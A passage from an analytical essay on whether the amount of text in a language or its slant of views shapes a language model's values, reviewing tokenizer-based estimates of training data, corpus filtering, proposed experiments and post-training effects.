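30*e* ≥ 10*e* + 30(1 − *e*), so *e* ≥ 0.60.

If it merged "qu" before "ng", then

*e* + 13(1 − *e*) ≥ 8*e*, so *e* ≤ 0.65.

Two merges are enough to place the English share between 60% and 65%. A real merge list gives thousands of such inequalities. They never all hold, because the researchers must count pairs in their own samples of each language instead of the developer's. The method therefore looks for the proportions that violate the inequalities least.

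Hayase and colleagues tested this on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures of ten languages. The typical error was about 0.015 percentage points, compared with 12 points for random guesses. But when they trained the tokenizers on web pages and counted the pairs in Wikipedia, the typical error rose to about 1.7 points. The method therefore works best when the researchers' samples resemble the developer's text, and researchers can't check that resemblance for a commercial model.

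They estimated that 39% of the training data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, up from 3% for GPT-3.5's. The table compares some of their estimates with each language's share of pages in Common Crawl.

| Language | GPT-4o's tokenizer data (% of bytes) | Common Crawl (% of pages) |
|---|---|---|
| French | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Russian | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| Spanish | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| German | 1.8 | 5.7 |
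| Arabic | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Chinese | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Japanese | 0.4 | 5.6 |

Bytes and pages are different units, and about a third of the tokenizer's data was computer code, so small differences mean little. But Arabic ranks far higher than on the web, and Chinese and Japanese rank far lower. If the estimates are roughly right, OpenAI did not take languages in the proportions a crawler finds them. An error of 1.7 points would be larger than several of these figures, though errors are probably smaller for languages with such small shares.

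### When the tokenizer's data differ from the model's

A developer can build a tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data for its first Llama model, but Hayase and colleagues estimated that books made up 23.1% of its tokenizer's data. They suspect that Meta used more books for the tokenizer because books have a more standard vocabulary than the web.

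Llama 3's added merges are a poor guide to how much non-English text the model was trained on. Meta started with GPT-3.5's merge list and added 27,744 merges. Hayase and colleagues estimated that about 48% of the data behind the new merges was not in English, but Meta put the non-English share of its high-quality training text at only "more than 5%". Meta seems to have added the merges to handle more languages efficiently.

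Developers also reuse tokenizers. GPT-4 uses the same one as GPT-3.5, and GPT-5 uses the same one as GPT-4o, so the merge list cannot show how OpenAI changed its training text between the two models in each pair. Anthropic kept its tokenizer private from Claude 3 onwards, so the method cannot be used on those models.

Even a perfect estimate would give each language's proportion of the data, but not its number of tokens or the views expressed in the text. Hayase and colleagues also separated some types of English text, such as books, web pages and academic papers, but with much larger errors than for languages, because these types share most of their vocabulary. State-controlled and independent news in the same language would presumably be even harder to tell apart.

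### Gambling advertisements in GPT-4o's vocabulary

The spam in GPT-4o's Chinese vocabulary is some evidence of what its training data contained. For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), six experts examined every Chinese token of more than two characters in that vocabulary and classified 773 of them, or 46.6%, as polluted. Most came from online gambling (27.7% of all the long tokens) or pornography (13.2%). In DeepSeek's vocabulary, the polluted share was 0.17%.

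This does not mean that nearly half of OpenAI's Chinese text was spam. Most Chinese words have one or two characters, and a longer string usually becomes a token only if many pages repeat it exactly, as happens with advertisements. In mC4, an open corpus that Zhang and colleagues could inspect, only about 2% of the Chinese text was polluted. On one news page in that corpus, the name of a lottery game appeared 67 times, mostly above and below an otherwise normal article.

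Zhang and colleagues also used tokens to estimate amounts of text. Tokens that enter the vocabulary early tend to be more frequent, so a token's position gives a rough estimate of how often it occurred. For mC4, this method gave a polluted share of 3.13%, when the true figure was 2.14%. For GPT-4o, they used the token for a Japanese adult film actress's name to estimate that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training text. When they mixed such pages into an open corpus at that rate and built a new tokenizer, her name appeared at almost the same position as in GPT-4o's vocabulary. That makes the estimate plausible, but they acknowledge that they cannot check it against OpenAI's data.

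It is also unclear how much of this text GPT-4o learned from. When asked, the model could repeat only 54% of the polluted tokens, compared with 96% of normal ones. One possible explanation is that OpenAI cleaned the data after building the tokenizer, but Zhang and colleagues think the spam was in the pretraining corpus and missing only from later training. They note that the model tends to answer one polluted token with other, related ones, an association it must have learned from some of its training text.

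An outsider could use the same approach to estimate how often the slogan "socialism with Chinese characteristics" appears in the corpus. But critics of the government use it too, so its frequency would not measure slant.

Spam could also distort the language estimates. Hayase and colleagues counted character pairs in an ordinary sample of Chinese web text. If OpenAI's Chinese sample contained far more gambling advertisements than theirs, the estimate of 0.8% for Chinese would be less reliable.

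### What European law requires developers to publish

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form, which it describes as a "common minimal baseline". The summary covers the size and languages of the training data, its sources, and how the provider processed it. The provider must describe public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data separately, and name the main web domains it scraped.

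These answers would help, but they are coarse. For text, the form has three size categories, which are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The largest size in the middle category is ten thousand times the smallest. A list of languages without token counts does not show which languages have little text. A list of domains would let researchers look for state broadcasters or Bible websites, as they have done with open corpora, but it would not show what share of the text in each language comes from those sites.

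Legislators wanted the summaries to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and the Act requires a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five. None came from a major provider, although several major providers had released updated models since the duty began in August 2025. The Commission's AI Office could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

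### Putting the clues together

Suppose a developer reports training a model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and an outsider estimates from its tokenizer that 0.8% of the data is Chinese. If the tokenizer and the model were trained on similar data, the corpus has at least 80 billion Chinese tokens. The outsider could then say with some confidence that Chinese is not a low-resource language for this model, and could roughly compare it with other languages. This estimate would be more relevant to the model than a count of websites, which doesn't reflect the developer's choice of data.

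The outsider would still not know *n* for a subject such as divorce or trust in the police. As for *c*, a memorisation test might show that the corpus contains some scripted news, but the result could be the same whether state media supply 1% or 60% of the text about the government. So an outsider cannot tell from the published clues whether a model's favourable answer about a government comes from its newspapers, from ordinary writers, or from post-training.

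Developers could close much of this gap without releasing their corpora. They could count documents by language and subject, and let outside readers rate a random sample of a few hundred documents on each subject under a confidentiality agreement. That would give *n* and *c* for the questions that matter most. Inspecting a corpus cannot give *k*, the amount of local text a model needs before that text counts as much as what it learned from other languages, because *k* depends on how the model learns.

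## Which experiments could separate the amount of text from its slant?

Researchers have to change the training text to find out how a model would have answered if its corpus had been different, because counting and reading the documents can't show this. The most direct experiment trains several small models on every combination of the amount of text in a language and the mix of views in that text. Statisticians call this a factorial design. Existing studies cover parts of it, and some methods that need less compute can fill in others.

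### A two-by-two experiment

Suppose researchers want to know what makes a model favourable to the government of a country with its own language. They train four models on the same English text, in which 30% of the passages about this government are favourable. Two of the models also get 1,000 passages about it in the local language, and the other two get 9,000. In each pair, one model's local passages are all by ordinary writers, and 40% of those passages are favourable. For the other model, the researchers replace half of the local passages with government propaganda, which raises the favourable share to 70%.

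The results below are invented. They come from the earlier illustrative formula, assuming that the English text carries as much weight as 1,000 local passages. Each figure is the percentage of a model's local-language answers that favour the government.

| Local text | 1,000 passages | 9,000 passages | Effect of more text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No propaganda | 35 | 39 | +4 |
| Half propaganda | 50 | 66 | +16 |
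| **Effect of propaganda** | **+15** | **+27** | |

Propaganda raises the figure by an average of 21 points across both amounts of text, which is the main effect of slant. Extra text raises it by an average of 10 points across both mixes, which is the main effect of amount. Propaganda adds 27 points in the larger corpus and 15 in the smaller one, so the interaction is 27 − 15 = 12 points. The effect is greater in the larger corpus because the model relies more on local text there.

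But a government's output may not grow in proportion to the other text in its language. Suppose it publishes 500 passages no matter how much other people write.

| Local text | 1,000 passages | 9,000 passages | Effect of more text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No propaganda | 35 | 39 | +4 |
| 500 propaganda passages | 50 | 42 | −8 |
| **Effect of propaganda** | **+15** | **+3** | |

Now propaganda has a much larger effect where text is scarce, and the interaction is −12 points. The main effect of amount is only −2 points, although extra text changes the answers in both rows. More ordinary text would dilute most of the propaganda, but researchers who reported only the averages would conclude that the amount of text hardly matters.

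The interaction also limits what researchers can learn by varying slant alone. Waight and colleagues further trained a model on scripted news when its earlier training had included very little Chinese. The same articles might have had far less effect on a model already trained on a lot of other Chinese text.

A small audit of chatbots fits the idea that slanted text has more influence on thinly covered subjects. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, gave four chatbots 13 prompts about claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites. The chatbots cited the network in 34 of 416 answers, almost always in reply to prompts about very specific claims that other media had not covered. However, ten of the 13 prompts were about such claims, so they would have drawn about 26 of the 34 citations even if coverage made no difference. The chatbots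 could also search the web, so the citations may reflect search results more than training.

### What the experiment must hold fixed

*Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) points out that earlier work with small models often changed the training budget, the tokenizer or the tests along with the corpus, which makes the effect of the corpus hard to isolate. A grid of amounts and mixes has the same problem, because adding 8,000 local passages either lengthens the training run or reduces the amount of English. Researchers could avoid this by padding the smaller corpora with text unrelated to the questions, such as computer code.

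These experiments would also need questions on many subjects. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* found that its corpora ranked in one order on a test of grammatical judgement and in the reverse order on a test of keeping track of a changing situation. Similarly, an effect on answers about the government may not carry over to answers about divorce.

The mix of views in a corpus is harder to control than the amount of text. A classifier like the one in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* could sort documents by slant, but documents that differ in slant usually differ in subject too. Rewriting the same content in several ways keeps the subject constant. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) does this for animal welfare and finds that text asserting a judgement shifts a model's reasoning more than text that only describes a situation.

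Researchers have already varied the amount of text in more than 10,000 small models covering over 250 languages (*When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, 2023). They trained the models on different amounts of text in the language itself and in other languages. For a low-resource language, adding a moderate amount of text from other languages helped about as much as adding up to 33% more text in that language. Larger amounts made the models worse. But the researchers did not vary the slant, and they measured how well each model predicted text, which doesn't show what opinions it would express.

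### English text, decade by decade

Researchers can use historical text to vary views within one language, because attitudes in 1950 differed from those in 2010. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) used separate word embeddings for each decade of English text. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) applied the idea to language models fine-tuned on books from single decades. The models' association of Islam with negative activities, such as defacing a monument, rose from 22% for the 1950s to 48% for the 2010s.

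*When More Data Is Not Enough* examines whether the amount of text matters as well. It is a one-page abstract, apparently written for George Washington University's 38th North American Conference on Chinese Linguistics in May 2026. The researchers started from BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that learns by filling in missing words. They continued pretraining it on English text from separate decades between the 1910s and the 2010s. They compared each version with a survey of attitudes to gender and with the real proportions of men and women in various occupations.

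The match with the survey did not improve linearly with the amount of training text. The researchers also built a series of corpora that started with the 1950s and added later decades up to the 2010s. The match with a 1950s survey did not steadily improve as these corpora grew. Their results resembled those for single decades, but lagged behind major historical events. The best match did not always come from text of the same period as the survey. For occupations, the results followed almost the same curve whether the job figures came from the 1950s, 1970s or 1990s.

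This experiment holds the language and starting model constant, but it doesn't vary the amount of text independently of its mix of views. Each added decade brings its own views, and there is little reason to expect text from the 2010s to bring a model closer to opinion in the 1950s. The lack of improvement is therefore weak evidence against a quantity effect. The effect could also be strong but nonlinear, as in the illustrative formula, where the first thousand passages matter far more than the tenth thousand. The abstract gives no corpus sizes or correlations, so readers can't judge how large an effect the test could have missed.

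A grid of samples that vary in size and decade could help separate the amount of text from its slant. *HistBERT* (2022), a version of BERT for historical English, used a corpus of 475 million words that mixes fiction, newspapers, magazines and other genres. Researchers could draw samples of 5, 10 and 20 million words from each decade of such a corpus, keeping the genres in equal proportions. Comparing samples from the same decade would show the effect of amount. Comparing samples of the same size from different decades would show the effect of changing views, combined with the effects of changes in vocabulary and subject.

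These experiments should also report results by subject. In *Evaluating Short-Term Temporal Fluctuations of Social Biases in Social Media Data* (2024), models trained on American text from 1810 to 2000 had fairly stable overall bias scores, while their scores for particular types of bias, such as religion and sexual orientation, fluctuated more.

### Six models with the same number of tokens

Nie, Fromm and colleagues (2024), in *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?*, trained six models from scratch, each with about 2.6 billion parameters and 52 billion tokens of mostly web text. They trained five of the models on a single language each (English, German, Spanish, French or Italian) and the sixth on all five languages, with 20% of its tokens in each.

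The team measured bias with about 1,500 pairs of nearly identical sentences, translated from English into the other four languages. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model favours the stereotype, minus 50, so a model with no preference scores 0. The team also gave the models a multiple-choice reading test on which random guessing would score 25%.

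| Language | Stereotype score, one-language model | Stereotype score, five-language model | Reading score, one-language model (%) | Reading score, five-language model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.9 | −1.6 | 31.7 | 27.0 |
| German | 8.6 | 0.9 | 35.3 | 27.8 |
| Spanish | 13.5 | 0.1 | 35.2 | 27.8 |
| French | 10.6 | −1.7 | 35.1 | 30.0 |
| Italian | 7.8 | −7.1 | 33.3 | 27.2 |

Nie and colleagues conclude that multilingual training reduces bias. But the five-language model also understands text less well, and a model that understood nothing would score close to 0 on stereotypes too. A second bias test raises the same doubt. Each question has three possible answers, one of which is "unknown". When "unknown" was correct, the one-language models chose it 4% to 7% of the time, and the five-language model 22% to 29%. When the passage contained the answer, accuracy was 47–49% for the one-language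 models and 41–44% for the five-language model. In both cases, the five-language model was closer to the 33% that guessing would produce. Guessing can't explain everything, though, since an Italian stereotype score of −7.1 is too far from 0 to be chance over 1,500 pairs.

The experiment equalises the total amount of text but not the amount in each language. German, for example, drops from 52 billion tokens to about 10 billion, while four other languages are added. Either change could have altered the score. Training a German-only model on 10 billion tokens would help separate the two effects. Comparing it with the larger German model would show the effect of less German text, and comparing it with the five-language model would show the effect of adding the other languages.

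Nie and colleagues also did not vary the views within any language, so the study does not test the effect of slant. Stereotypes are a narrow part of what people value. The sentence pairs reflect American stereotypes, and 97% of them are unfit for use, according to a critique that the team cites.

### Translating one corpus into several languages

Translation can keep the content of a corpus fixed while its language changes. *Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language* (2024) describes using a language model to translate English educational web pages into French, German and Spanish. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) extends the approach to ten languages, starting from 100 billion tokens of English. Both papers describe training a new model on the resulting corpus.

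If such a model still gave different opinions in French and German, the cause would have to be the languages themselves, the translation or the wording of the questions, because the French and German text would contain the same views. Translated corpora could therefore show how large a gap a language audit would find even when the two bodies of text don't differ in their views.

Experiments in which the local text has the same views as the English text are less useful for measuring the pull of English, because the illustrative formula predicts the same answer however much local text there is. To measure that pull, researchers would have to translate text with different views. For instance, they might translate essays by Iranian writers into Danish and train models on different amounts of them alongside the same English text.

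All of this assumes that translation preserves the views in the original, which is least certain in low-resource languages, where machine translation is weakest. Translating billions of tokens is also expensive, but smaller sets of translations can still help. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) keeps a passage fixed and measures how much the corresponding text in another language helps a model predict it. A similar test on opinionated passages could show how heavily a model relies on other languages.

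### Equal amounts of text in 350 languages

In *Goldfish*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) released 1,154 small models, each trained on a single language. For each language, they trained models on 5 MB, 10 MB, 100 MB and 1 GB of text, up to the largest size for which they had enough. Because some scripts take more bytes than others, they scaled these sizes so that each held about as much content as the same size of English text. Khmer, for example, needs 3.91 times as many bytes as English.

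These models allow two comparisons. The datasets for each language are random samples from the same collection, so comparing its 100 MB and 1 GB models varies the amount of text but not the mix. The 5 MB and 10 MB models have fewer parameters, so they are comparable only with each other. Comparing models of two languages at the same dataset size holds the amount of text constant. Each model has also learned almost nothing from other languages, so English has little influence on the non-English models.

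Comparing languages at the same size isolates slant only if the collections cover similar subjects and genres. Chang and colleagues warn that they do not, since one language may have mostly news and another mostly books or social media. A difference between the Turkish and Icelandic models could therefore come from genre rather than slant. The 1 GB size is also available for only 83 languages, which excludes most languages where scarce text is a concern.

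A bigger problem is that the models, though they judge grammar well, score close to chance on reading and reasoning. Even the English model trained on 1 GB completes "Goldfish are" with "a species of fish that are found in the sea". Such a model can't answer a survey. Researchers could instead compare the probabilities it gives to two sentences that express opposite opinions, as the stereotype tests do.

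Training larger models would be feasible. Chang and colleagues used 1.65 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations for all their models combined, less than 1/1,900 of the computation used to train GPT-3. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, a two-by-two grid of models as large as those of Nie and colleagues, with three training runs per cell, would need about 10²² operations, or 3% of GPT-3's total. Assembling text with controlled views in a small language would probably be harder than obtaining the computation.

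### Sudden changes in supply

Researchers could use a natural experiment, an event that abruptly changes the supply of text for reasons unrelated to what people think. They could train small models on text from before and after the event, then compare the change in the models' range of values with the change for a similar language or subject that the event did not affect. A government's ban on a site like Wikipedia might be such an event, but it would usually change slant as well as amount because it removes particular contributors along with the text.

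Publishers' decisions to block AI crawlers have the same problem. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined robots.txt files, which tell crawlers what they may collect. Among sites with such a file, 9.1% of misinformation sites excluded at least one AI crawler, compared with 60.0% of reputable news sites, up from 23% in September 2023. Blocking can also change the balance between languages. When the developers of an open Swiss model applied recent opt-outs to their older training data as well, English lost more tokens than the other languages, *Apertus* (2025) reports.

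Decisions by web platforms come closer to a random change. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) surveyed 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites. Default settings by platforms and hosting companies accounted for 78% of the opt-outs from AI training on the Czech list, and for 15% to 20% on the Polish, Hungarian and German ones. When a platform changes its default, thousands of sites opt out whatever their owners believe. But some of the main platforms with such defaults host online shops, whose pages rarely discuss religion or the police. The change is also hard to measure because lists drawn from Common Crawl leave out sites that block its crawler. Lawenda found that such lists missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs for this reason.

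Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of opt-outs in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on an English web corpus and another on the same corpus without the sites that had opted out, which held 8% of its tokens. For a third model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so other pages replaced the removed ones, and the comparison varied the composition of the text but not its amount.

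Average scores on tests of general knowledge were nearly identical, at 42.5, 42.8 and 42.6. Fan and colleagues suggest that republished articles and other sources filled the gap. The share of documents with a long passage in common with the *New York Times* fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. They did not test values. A model can learn a fact that appears on only a few pages, but the balance of opinion could shift if news articles are replaced by personal blogs, whose share of the corpus rose. Giving models like these a values questionnaire would be an easy next step.

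### Tracing answers back to documents

Researchers can also trace a model's answer back to the training documents that influenced it most. If an answer in Khmer traced back mostly to English documents, that would suggest a shortage of Khmer text. If it traced back to Khmer pages from a single publisher, slant would be the more likely explanation.

The influence of a document is the change in a model's error on some test passage if the document had been missing from training. Measuring this exactly would take a new training run for every document, so researchers estimate it. A method called TracIn uses gradients, which describe how the error on a piece of text changes as the model's parameters change. For a training document *z* and a test passage *t*, it computes

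influence(*z*, *t*) = Σₑ ∇*L*(*t*, θₑ) · ∇*L*(*z*, θₑ),

where *L* is the error and θₑ are the parameters at saved point *e* in training. The result is large and positive when learning from *z* also reduces the error on *t*.

Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023), in *How do languages influence each other?*, used a version of this method on a multilingual model. They fine-tuned it to recognise paraphrases, with 2,000 translated examples in each of five languages, then looked at the 100 most influential examples for each test item. For every language except Korean, more than half of those examples still came from other languages after they doubled the data in that language. Adding text in a language may therefore reduce the model's reliance on other languages only slowly. But recognising paraphrases is very different from expressing opinions, and the calculation took so much computing power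 that they used only 125 test items and 10,000 training examples, whereas a pretraining corpus has billions of documents.

Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, applied newer methods to values. They studied 125 edits in which volunteers had added sourced material on animal welfare to Wikipedia articles, many of them about food companies. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on 118 of the added passages and 118 random Wikipedia passages. In each of five training runs, the ten passages that most influenced the model's answers to animal welfare questions all came from the volunteers. For other questions about the same companies, only four to six of the top ten did.

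That result shows the influence of topic more than of slant. The random passages were not about animal welfare, so any text on the subject might have worked as well as the volunteers' edits. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they measured how well the model predicts text, not what a chatbot would say. Gnauck belongs to the volunteer group, and the paper recommends such editing to campaigners. A better control would be passages about the same farms and companies written from the industry's point of view.

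These methods assume that a document's estimated influence matches how removing it would change the model's answers. Fan and colleagues retrained their models partly because they doubted this assumption, since a model's error on a text does not directly indicate how it performs on a task.

Searching for text is much faster than estimating influence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches trillions of training tokens for passages that exactly match a model's output. The tool works only for models with open corpora, and it misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in code was enough to break up the matches. Opinions are even easier to reword, so an answer about divorce may match no document even if thousands influenced it.

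## Would a more balanced corpus make models more pluralist?

Developers who want a more pluralist model have three options. Adding text in small languages, or giving those languages more weight in training, addresses the quantity effect. Changing the mix of views within a language addresses the composition effect. Changing post-training affects which of the views in the corpus the finished assistant will express.

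### A model for 34 European languages

Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, describe an attempt to change both the weights and the mix. The team, from the Latvian language technology company Tilde, trained an open model with 30 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. They object that other European models only limit the share of English. EuroLLM, for example, still takes about half of its training data from English and only 9% from all the smaller European languages combined.

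The first method was upsampling, or showing the model the same documents more than once. Documents in the smaller languages appeared up to 2.5 times, while English stayed at 397 billion tokens.

| Language | Distinct tokens (billions) | Tokens after upsampling (billions) | English tokens for each one, before | English tokens for each one, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 1.7 | 3.9 | 234 | 102 |
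| Latvian | 9.8 | 22.9 | 41 | 17 |
| Lithuanian | 18.0 | 26.1 | 22 | 15 |
| Russian | 77.5 | 77.5 | 5 | 5 |

Large gaps remained, so the team also controlled the order of the text, which researchers call a curriculum. For the first 7.5% of training and the last 25%, they trained the model on the languages in even proportions. In between, they kept closer to the languages' natural proportions to use the much larger supply of English, German and French. The two even phases could only be approximately even, because they contain 650 billion tokens, while Latgalian, a regional language of Latvia, had about 30 million tokens in the whole run.

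The model writes the smaller languages well. Professional editors found fewer than one error per 100 words in its Latvian, compared with three for EuroLLM and almost ten for Google's Gemma 2. On national school exams it scored 66.6%, ahead of EuroLLM (62.5%) but behind Gemma 2 (71.2%).

None of this shows that the model represents Latvian opinion any better. Bergmanis and colleagues did not test for political or cultural bias, because they found no suitable tests for most of their languages and thought translated American tests would be invalid. They also lacked the resources to train comparison models without the upsampling or the curriculum. Rystrøm and colleagues found that skill in a language does not reliably bring a model closer to its speakers' values, so the model's good Latvian is weak evidence that it is more pluralist.

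### Why repetition adds weight but no new views

Training a model on a Latvian essay twice gives the essay more weight relative to English text, but it still contains only one writer's opinion. In the earlier divorce example, the model answered 5 instead of 3 in both imaginary languages, one with scarce but faithful text and the other with plentiful text that averaged 4.5. If a developer repeats all the local text 2.5 times, and a repeated passage counts as much as a new one, the answer falls to 4.1 in the language with scarce text but only to 4.7 in the language with slanted text. No amount of repetition could bring the second answer below 4.5, the average of the slanted text.

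Real repetition helps less than this. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that it uses computation without a proportionate gain in information. They stopped at 2.5 readings partly because earlier research suggested that models start to memorise documents after three or four.

Upsampling also preserves the gaps in the original text. If Bible websites supply half of a language's documents, they will still supply half after upsampling, and a view that nobody has written down will be missing until someone writes it down. Kazemi and colleagues recommend building multilingual models from the ground up and fine-tuning them on more varied local data, as some African projects do. That would help more than upsampling, but it would change the composition of the corpus as well as the amount of text, because new contributors will rarely hold the same mix of views as the old ones.

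### Filtering Russian text by topic

The Tilde team had plenty of Russian text but was concerned about its slant. They first blocked websites, including the Pravda network and outlets under European Union sanctions, a step they regard as a legal obligation. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining text, so they used a statistical topic model to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

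Bergmanis and colleagues filtered out these topics because, they argue, Russian law punishes one side of the debates, so Russian web text on them reflects legal suppression instead of a consensus in society. Since March 2022, people who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine have risked up to 15 years in prison, and in December 2022 Russia widened its ban on "LGBT propaganda". This is a strong reason not to treat the text as a record of what Russians think, but a weaker reason to delete whole topics, because a topic filter doesn't distinguish between the two sides. An essay by an exiled critic of the war uses many of the same keywords as an official speech in its favour. The team accepts that the filter may have removed social and cultural nuance, for instance from forums.

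The filter also changes amount and composition at once. Suppose a question about gay rights has answers from 1 (hostile) to 10 (supportive). Russian text averages 2, text in the other languages averages 7, and Russians' private opinions average 4. If the Russian text has four times the weight of the other text, the model answers 3, one point below the private average. If the filter removes 95% of the Russian text and its weight falls in proportion, the model answers 6.2, more than two points above that average. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism follows from cross-lingual transfer. Deleting Russian text gives more weight to the views of Poles, Germans and Americans, but it doesn't recover the views of Russians who are afraid to publish.

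Filtering also depends on the developer's judgement about which topics and languages need it. Bergmanis and colleagues say that the other languages in their corpus come from places where people can express a range of views on these subjects. One of those languages is Turkish, and Turkey is in the worst category of the World Press Freedom Index, so readers may well disagree about which languages to filter. Leaving everything in would also have been a judgement, because Russian criminal law would then have determined much of the model's training text about the war.

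Without a comparison model, nobody knows what the filter did to the answers. The team warns that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda.

### How much cultural content reaches post-training

A developer could balance the pretraining corpus perfectly and then post-train the model on data with hardly any cultural content. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) measured how much cultural content the data contains at each stage of training. They used the language model Command A to tag 5.6 million items from ten datasets. An item counted as cultural if it involved customs, values, social behaviour or stereotypes, or just mentioned things like local food, holidays or currency.

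| Dataset | Use | Cultural items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65.0 |
| Dolci Instruct | Example answers | 12.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Preferences between answers | 17.9 |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | 0.8 |
| Aya Dataset | Example answers from volunteers in many countries | 68.0 |
| ShareLM | Users' real conversations with AI | 23.9 |

A change in subject matter accounts for somewhat more than half of the drop in the share of cultural items, from 65% in CulturaX to 12% in Dolci Instruct. Mathematics makes up 42% of the tagged items in Dolci Instruct, and few mathematics problems have any cultural content. If every subject in Dolci Instruct had kept its rate of cultural items from CulturaX, about 35% of the items would have been cultural.

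The method may explain part of the rest. Sahu and colleagues tagged whole documents in the pretraining data but only the users' prompts in the post-training data, and a long web page is much more likely to mention a festival than a one-line question is. Their sample of CulturaX also took the same number of documents from almost every language, so the 65% does not describe a corpus that is mostly English.

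The tags are rough. The team checked them with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On whether and how an item was cultural, agreement among three human annotators ranged from 0.24 (French) to 0.57 (Korean), and the tagger's agreement with the human majority ranged from 0.11 (traditional Chinese) to 0.61 (Hindi). Agreement about the place an item referred to was much higher, mostly above 0.8. I would trust the large contrast between web text and reasoning data, but not a difference of a few points, such as the one between Dolci Instruct and UltraFeedback.

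Sahu and colleagues then tested two ways of using the tags, on small multilingual models with 3.35 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned a finished assistant on only the cultural items from a translated version of Dolci Instruct. Its accuracy on NormAd, which asks whether behaviour is acceptable in a given country, rose by 0.2 points, and its mathematics score fell by 5. This is less surprising given that translation, like upsampling, adds text without adding new authors. The team had translated 50,000 English prompts into 66 languages, so the 475,000 cultural items probably came from only about 7,000 different prompts.

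The other method, which kept all the data and attached the tags to it, worked better. The team left out many of the tags at random so that the model could also work without them. Accuracy was 8 points higher than after training on the same data without tags on NormAd and 6 points higher on a test of stereotypes, but 1 point lower on BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge. The tags also recorded each item's subject, task, place and language, so the gains may not come from the cultural tags. None of the tests measured whether the model could express a wider range of opinions.

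### Does post-training narrow the range of answers?

Post-training can suppress views even when its data contain plenty of culture. The standard method rewards preferred answers while penalising the model for moving away from its pretrained version. For a choice between two views, the best solution to this trade-off is

odds after training = odds before × *e*^(βΔ),

where Δ is the difference in reward and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose a view has a 20% share after pretraining, the other view earns the higher reward, and βΔ is 4. The 20% view ends up in about 0.5% of answers. If a better-balanced corpus had raised its share to 50% beforehand, it would still end up in only 1.8%.

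Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested the effects of this kind of pressure. They trained copies of three models to favour one side on questions about everyday decisions where cultures differ, such as whether to put personal choice or the group first. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, the models also stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the opposing side, and they could usually no longer tell which of the two answers matched that side.

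A little extra training on matching answers to viewpoints raised the Llama model's success at following either side from near zero to over 90%, and the model mostly kept its trained default. The extra training and the test used similar prompts, so this result may overstate the recovery. Still, it suggests that post-training had made the opposing view hard to elicit but had not erased it. Dierking and colleagues deliberately made their post-training one-sided, whereas commercial post-training mixes many goals.

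Ordinary post-training also seems to narrow answers, though usually less drastically. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) gave models short descriptions of real World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries and asked for each person's answer to six questions. The standard deviation of the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B's answers was 1.22 times that of the human answers. After training on example answers, the first stage in building the open assistant Tulu 3, this ratio fell to 0.59, while accuracy rose by less than one point. Before post-training, the ratio was the same for the five Western countries as for the other seven. Afterwards it was 0.81 for the Western countries and 0.43 for the rest.

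The human spread is not quite the right standard for this test. Someone who knew the survey perfectly but had only the short descriptions would predict the most likely answer for each person, and those predictions would have only about 31% of the human spread. The pretrained model's wide spread probably also includes some random error, but of all the models Ziaei tested, that model came closest to the real distributions of answers.

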